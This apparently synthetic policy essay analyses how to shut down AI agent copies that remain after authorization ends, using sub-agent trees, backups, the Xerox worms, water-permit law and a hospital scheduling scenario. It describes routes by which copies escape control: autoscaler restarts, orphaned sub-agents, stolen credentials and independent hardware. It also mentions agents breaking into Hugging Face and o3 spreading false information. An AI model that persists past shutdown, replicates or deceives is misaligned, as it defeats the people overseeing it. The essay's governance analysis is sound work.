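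An order to shut down a "technology" presumably applies to every instance the company runs, because the bill defines the technology as an AI system rather than a single running copy. But the bill doesn't explicitly require the company to prevent restarts. A company could stop all its instances at noon and confirm this to the Secretary, and an autoscaler could start replacements a minute later. An audit might catch that, and the Secretary would probably consider the order violated. The rules could prevent this dispute by requiring companies to disable automatic restarts before shutting down and to confirm later that no instances have restarted.

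The bill would also do little about copies outside the company's control. A developer that only publishes weights for download may not count as offering a hosted service, although the Secretary could consider how companies release weights when updating the definitions.

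## What should happen to copies that remain after withdrawal?

Copies of the agent may still exist after the engineer has set her service to zero instances, revoked the credentials and stopped every process she knows about. The previous night's backup may contain one, and a customer may be running another under a contract he considers valid.

### Five kinds of remaining copy

| Remaining copy | Who can find it | Who can stop it |
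|---|---|---|
| Instance still running in the approver's account | The approver, from the account's list of machines | The approver |
| Sub-agent whose parent has stopped | Whoever operates the software that started it, if that software keeps a record | The same operator |
| Stored copy or backup | Whoever manages the storage | Nobody has to stop it, but the holder can delete or lock it |
| Copy that someone else lawfully holds | The holder, and the approver if she kept a list | The holder, or the developer if the copy needs a hosted model |
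| Copy made outside the authorization | Sometimes nobody | Whoever controls the machine |

An approver can miss instances even in its own account, where they should be easy to deal with. In July, OpenAI found one more model version running six days after it had shut down the rest of the family. Staff can also set up agents without telling anyone. Blycha and colleagues believe this now happens inside most organisations, often without the directors' knowledge. An approver who works from a list of approved agents will miss these agents.

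The engineer may also find a copy but be unable to tell which authorization it belongs to. Reid and colleagues of the Gradient Institute recommend giving each instance its own identifier, so that people can tell it apart from otherwise identical instances in a log. If 50 agents share one service account, she can cut off all 50 but can't pick out the 20 she no longer authorizes.

Stored copies do nothing until someone starts them, which makes them easy to forget. Suppose a company keeps each nightly backup for 90 days. It withdraws an agent's authorization in March, has a disk failure in April and restores everything from a February backup. The agent comes back, along with the old settings file that allows 50 instances. Deleting one agent from 90 backups is tedious, so the company could keep its record of withdrawals somewhere the restoration doesn't overwrite, and have its software check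 that record before starting any agent. It could also encrypt each agent's saved state under a separate key and destroy the key on withdrawal, although that would destroy evidence if the agent had done something wrong.

Copies that other people lawfully hold are harder to remove, because the approver has to ask the holders to delete them. A licence may oblige a holder to do so, but the approver can rarely check that the copy is gone. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much control one organisation has. A single organisation may govern every agent, several may share an environment under agreed rules, or agents may operate on public infrastructure that no central authority governs. The deploying organisation has fewer controls at each step, and it may have none over a copy on a stranger's machine.

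Some copies made outside an authorization are still under control. A fifty-first process in the engineer's own account is unauthorized, but she can stop it immediately, or she may prefer to keep it if the service really needs 51. Under an American water regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nationwide Permit Program* (2011), an official may let unauthorized fill stay in place if a permit would normally have covered it, but someone who knowingly broke the rules should face a penalty. A similar rule for copies would settle whether the fifty-first process could stay, without treating it as approved beforehand.

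### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

Reid and colleagues warn that if somebody shuts down a supervisor agent that has started ten sub-agents and given each a task, the sub-agents may carry on with nobody governing or even seeing them. They take this as a sign that the organisation isn't properly tracking its agents from start to shutdown.

Some software keeps agents running on purpose. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a system in which a background program owns each agent's session, so the agent keeps working after the user closes the window. Sub-agents follow the same rules as the agent that started them. A session can be running, idle or inactive. An inactive session is no longer in memory but can be recovered from disk, so an operator who counts only running processes would miss it. However, the system keeps a tree of all sessions, including those of sub-agents, and users who know to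 check it can find them without difficulty.

*EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, frees a sub-agent's memory and closes its files and connections by default when the sub-agent finishes. This cleanup helps less with a sub-agent that never finishes. The framework also retries a failed sub-agent up to twice by default, so if it counts a manually stopped sub-agent as failed, the operator may have to stop it three times.

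The three controls that Reid and colleagues recommend come from an analytical framework, not an experiment, so it's worth considering how each could fail.

**Recursive shutdown** means that when a supervisor agent shuts down, it signals its sub-agents to shut down too. Reid and colleagues want every supervisor to have this ability built in. It works when the supervisor shuts down in an orderly way, but if the supervisor crashes or an operator kills its process, it may never send the signal. The software that runs the agents is better suited to shutting down the sub-agents, because it keeps running after the supervisor stops. L3M, the Amazon researchers' system, uses this approach.

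**Limited lifespans** stop the sub-agents that the signal did not reach. If no sub-agent may run for more than an hour, one that started a minute before its supervisor stopped has at most 59 minutes left. As with leases, a sub-agent must not outlast the one that started it, or the chain of sub-agents can continue indefinitely.

Population ceilings limit how many sub-agents may run at once on a platform, how often they may call services and how much computing they may use. Ceilings alone do not shut down sub-agents that remain after withdrawal. If the ceiling is 100 and 100 abandoned sub-agents are running, they can all continue, and the platform will refuse to start new ones. This is a nuisance for the operator, but she would at least learn that something is wrong.

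Reid and colleagues classify recursive shutdown as prevention and the other two as recovery, which seems right. They add that in long chains of delegation, a withdrawal has to interrupt agents in the middle of a task. If the software checks permission only when a task begins, an agent whose authorization is withdrawn one hour into a six-hour task would keep working for another five hours.

### The Xerox worms

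Engineers faced leftover copies of a program more than forty years ago. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where over 100 computers shared one network and many stood idle at night. A worm was a program that ran on several computers at once, in parts called segments. When a segment disappeared, perhaps because a user had come back and restarted her machine, the others looked for an idle machine and copied the program onto it.

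The worms were informally authorized. They depended on the cooperation of the people whose machines they used, and those people worried about their disks. So Shoch and Hupp left out the disk-writing software and could assure everyone that no worm could write to a disk. They also limited the number of copies. In the simplest design, each segment stored the total number of machines the worm should use.

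One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines, and in the morning they found that dozens had crashed. If someone restarted one, the worm soon loaded its program onto it and crashed it again. Because a crashed machine didn't count as a working segment, the worm kept looking for more machines. Shoch and Hupp suspected that one copy of the program had become corrupted on its way between machines. They couldn't tell which machines in the large building still held live segments, and some of the machines they needed to check were in locked rooms.

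The researchers had anticipated a problem like this and built in an emergency stop. From a separate control program, they sent a message across the network that stopped every worm, whatever else it was doing. About 100 machines were left dead, and nobody could restart them over the network, so people had to walk to them.

The worms had no means of writing to a disk, and Shoch and Hupp never found a case in which one had tried, so the promise about disks held. The limit on the number of copies was only a figure that each copy carried and was supposed to act on, and it failed. Shoch and Hupp later added an independent program, the "worm watcher", which monitored the network and could shrink or shut down a worm that grew too large. After the test period the worms behaved well, and one ran for over a month until somebody stopped it.

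They also set each segment of one test worm to expire after a random interval, to exercise the copying mechanism. The worm replaced every segment that expired. Giving copies a limited lifespan doesn't reduce their number if they can replace the ones that expire.

The emergency stop worked under favourable conditions. Every live segment was on one network, still had the code that listened for messages intact, and had no tendency to resist. A modern agent that had copied itself to a stranger's machine might meet none of these conditions. Another approach is to find and stop the copies one by one. In the early 1970s a program called Creeper moved between computers on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, and a later version sometimes copied itself as well. As Shoch and Hupp recount, somebody responded with Reaper, a program that moved through the same network, looked for copies of Creeper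 and logged them out. An AI version of Reaper would also have to enter other people's machines, and would need its own authorization.

### Is it a violation to keep a copy running?

Suppose an agent makes a copy on Monday under a valid authorization. The operator withdraws the authorization on Tuesday, and the copy is still running on Friday. Has anyone broken a ban on unauthorized replication?

On its ordinary meaning, the Beijing line doesn't prohibit a copy from remaining after approval is withdrawn. It says that a system shouldn't be able to "copy or improve itself" without approval. The only copying took place on Monday, with approval, and the copy has simply continued to exist since then. The later campaign's line about systems that replicate has the same gap. A company could withdraw every authorization it had given, leave all its copies running for ten years and comply with both lines,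 provided none of the copies could make another.

That proviso has some force, because both lines cover what a system is *able* to do. But the company could satisfy it by removing the tool for starting other agents, and the copy could then run indefinitely.

Whether a copy can stay depends on what the authorization was for, and American water law offers a comparison. Under the same federal rules, work that a builder finished while a permit was in force, such as a culvert, stays authorized after the permit ends, but work still in progress has to end within a set time. By the same reasoning, if the authorization was to *make* the copy, the work was finished on Monday and the copy can stay, but if it was to *run* the copy, the work is still in progress and has to end within a set time.

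An AI agent that keeps running after permission is withdrawn is more like a dinner guest who has been asked to leave than like a culvert. A culvert does roughly the same thing every year, while a running agent keeps taking new actions, and people who fear replication mostly fear what the copies will go on to do. The guest entered lawfully, but she becomes a trespasser if she stays after she has had a reasonable time to go.

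Because the words "copy" and "replicate" don't stretch this far, drafters would need a separate duty. It could be one sentence:

> Anyone who controls a copy made by an AI system must stop it if they know or ought to know that no authorization now covers it. They must do so within the time the authorization allowed, or immediately if it allowed none, and must not restart it.

This puts the duty on people and companies, who can be fined, rather than on the copy. A customer isn't in breach until she knows, or should know, about the withdrawal. Backups can stay where they are as long as nobody starts them, which preserves evidence for investigators. A copy that was never authorized gets no grace period, though the person who controls it could still ask for a new authorization, as with the fifty-first process.

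A separate duty would also be easier to enforce than the ban itself. An inspector can prove that a copy has outlasted its authorization by finding it running today and checking that no current authorization covers it, whereas proving unauthorized replication requires her to reconstruct what happened months ago and who had agreed to it.

The objection is that companies will always miss something, and a duty like this could turn every forgotten process into an offence. Much therefore depends on how "ought to know" is interpreted. A company that counted its copies after the withdrawal and overlooked one on an obscure machine should be treated more leniently than one that never counted. The duty also can't cover a copy that nobody controls.

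### Four rules for one hospital group

How quickly should copies have to stop? Suppose a large hospital group runs 1,000 copies of an agent that books appointments, operating theatres and staff shifts. At noon on a Monday, the executive who authorized the copies withdraws the authorization.

The table compares four rules, assuming that a wind-down removes instances at a steady pace over 30 days and that about 2% of running instances crash or stop for repairs each day. The 2% rate matters only if a rule forbids replacing those instances.

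| Rule | Running after 1 day | After 30 days | After a year | Total days of running in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate termination | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wind-down over 30 days | 967 | 0 | 0 | about 15,000 |
| Existing copies may continue, without new ones | 980 | 545 | probably none | about 50,000 |
| Transfer to a new approver | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 365,000 |

If each instance makes a dangerous mistake once in 5,000 days of running, the wind-down would lead to about 3 such mistakes, continued permission to 10, and a transfer to 73 in the first year. The table leaves out the harm from stopping, which may be much larger.

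**Immediate termination** has the most famous supporters. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the first IDAIS meeting, held near Oxford, called for red lines that would trigger "immediate termination of an AI system — including all copies". The argument for it is that whoever withdraws an authorization may not know what has gone wrong or how far it has spread, and can stop every copy without finding out first. Copies of one system probably share its faults, so if one of 1,000 misbehaves, the other 999 can't be assumed safe just because they haven't done so yet.

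But suppose the instances make 40,000 bookings a day and staff with telephones can make 4,000. After one day the group is 36,000 bookings behind, and some of those are for cancer patients. The executive knows this in advance, so she will hesitate to withdraw the authorization. A rule under which every withdrawal causes a crisis may deter executives from withdrawing authorizations even when they should.

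The Oxford statement applies only once a system has crossed a red line, so it doesn't cover an executive who withdraws an authorization because the group has bought a different product. The scientists also asked for shutdown procedures that are both rapid and safe, and in a hospital those two goals can conflict.

In another respect the statement may be too broad, since it leaves open what counts as the system. Suppose the hospital group's agents copy themselves without permission. If the fault is in the model, it makes sense for the developer to also terminate the same model at an airline that configured it properly. But if somebody misconfigured the hospital's agents, terminating the airline's would be a drastic response to somebody else's mistake.

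"All copies" presumably includes those that other people lawfully hold. The scientists wanted governments to cooperate to create and preserve the capacity for such shutdowns, but nobody can shut down every copy of a model whose weights are already public. Taken literally, the demand is a reason not to publish the weights of any model that might cross a red line. The same statement recommends compulsory registration of powerful models, "including open-source copies and derivatives", so its signatories seem to have expected that some would be published. A register would help governments find the holders who had signed up, but the holders they most wanted to find probably wouldn't register.

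**A fixed wind-down period** gives the hospital group time to hire staff or install another system. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers uses this rule in its nationwide permits for wetlands. If a permit expires or the Corps changes or revokes it, a builder who has already started, or has signed a contract to start, gets twelve months to finish. In the latest round, the old permits expired on 14 March 2026, and work under way by then may continue until 14 March 2027. The Corps refused a request for a grace period of two to five years because, in its experience since 1991, one year had been enough.

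Twelve months would be far too long for most AI agents. A builder needs the time to finish because a half-built culvert is useless and may do more damage than a finished one, but a scheduling agent can stop after its next booking. The hospital needs time only to replace the scheduling service, so the period allowed after withdrawal should depend on how long that takes.

The main argument against a wind-down is that it lets agents run for another 30 days, whatever the owner's reason for withdrawing authorization. If they have been sending patients to the wrong clinic, 30 days is unacceptable. The federal rules let an official cut the grace period short for a particular project in such cases. He can suspend its authorization in writing, by the fastest means available, and order the builder to stop. The builder may ask for a meeting within 10 days, and the official then reinstates, changes or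 revokes the authorization. Work stays stopped in the meantime. Hospitals could use the same arrangement, with 30 days as the default and an immediate stop for anything dangerous.

**Letting existing copies continue but allowing no new ones** seems fair. Each copy was lawful when the system made it, and the hospital relied on that. The number of copies will fall by itself, and nobody has to switch one off in the middle of a booking.

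Letting the old instances run without replacing them is still the worst of the four options for software. Updating an agent or moving it to another machine normally means starting a new instance. If the hospital may not do that, it can't correct a fault in the old ones. After 30 days, 545 instances would be booking operations with software that nobody is allowed to repair. The hospital would also have a reason to keep those instances alive as long as possible, because it couldn't replace them. The decline depends entirely on how often instances crash. If only 0.1% stopped each day, almost 700 would still be running after a year.

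**Transfer to a new approver** makes sense when nothing is wrong with the agents. Perhaps the executive is leaving, or her department no longer wants responsibility for scheduling. If a colleague is willing to take over, stopping 1,000 useful instances would harm patients without protecting anyone.

A transfer can cancel a withdrawal. If the executive stopped the agents because she distrusted them, her decision has little effect if the finance director, who likes what they save, can authorize them again an hour later. The new approver should read why the old authorization ended, give a new one, and accept responsibility for the copies that already exist. The Corps treats unfinished work similarly. A builder who can't finish within the twelve months needs authorization under the new permits, and the project has to meet their conditions even if it met the old ones.

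Transferring an authorization takes time, and the agents need some status while the new approver reviews it. The most workable arrangement is therefore probably a short wind-down period during which someone else may take over the authorization. If nobody has done so by the end, the remaining copies stop. If the authorization was withdrawn for safety reasons, they stop immediately, and anyone who wants them restarted has to make the case while they are off.

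### Refusing service to remaining copies

These rules don't help with copies that the approver can't reach. One proposal is to cut such copies off from whatever they need from other people. Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. When an agent asks to rent a machine, call a hosted model or make a payment, the business would ask for its credential, check the authorization behind it, and refuse if that authorization has ended.

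Refusing service to the remaining copies would often work well. Many agents can do nothing without a hosted model, so one company can stop them by refusing access. An agent that has its own weights still needs a rented machine, which it may lose at the end of the month if it can't pay.

A business's refusal to serve an agent applies only to that business. In the AI Village, an experiment in which several models shared a group chat and a set of files, OpenAI's o3 kept spreading false information for months, and the operator eventually banned it. Reid and colleagues call this a genuine remedy, but point out that it came after the damage and applied only on that operator's platform. If 99 cloud companies check credentials and one doesn't, remaining copies will end up at the one that doesn't. An agent might also use a stolen credential, or pay someone to rent a machine in their own name.

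A copy on independent hardware may be able to keep running without anyone's permission. Suppose an open model is stored on a powerful computer in a garage, and the computer's owner doesn't know or care that the authorization has ended. The copy needs only electricity. It can work on the files on the computer and start more instances until the machine runs out of capacity. With an internet connection, it can also attack other machines, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did, because breaking in doesn't require an authorized credential. Few copies can run this way while capable models need a data centre, but Blycha and colleagues warn that this may soon change.

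Refusing service can still help people find such a copy. If the copy tries to rent a second machine and a cloud company refuses, the company has a record of the request and usually of the network address it came from. One refusal is weak evidence, because an expired credential is usually an administrative mistake. Several refusals from the same address, all involving credentials derived from one withdrawn authorization, would be a good reason to contact the address's internet provider. The provider can disconnect the machine, and the machine's owner, or the police with a warrant, can switch it off.
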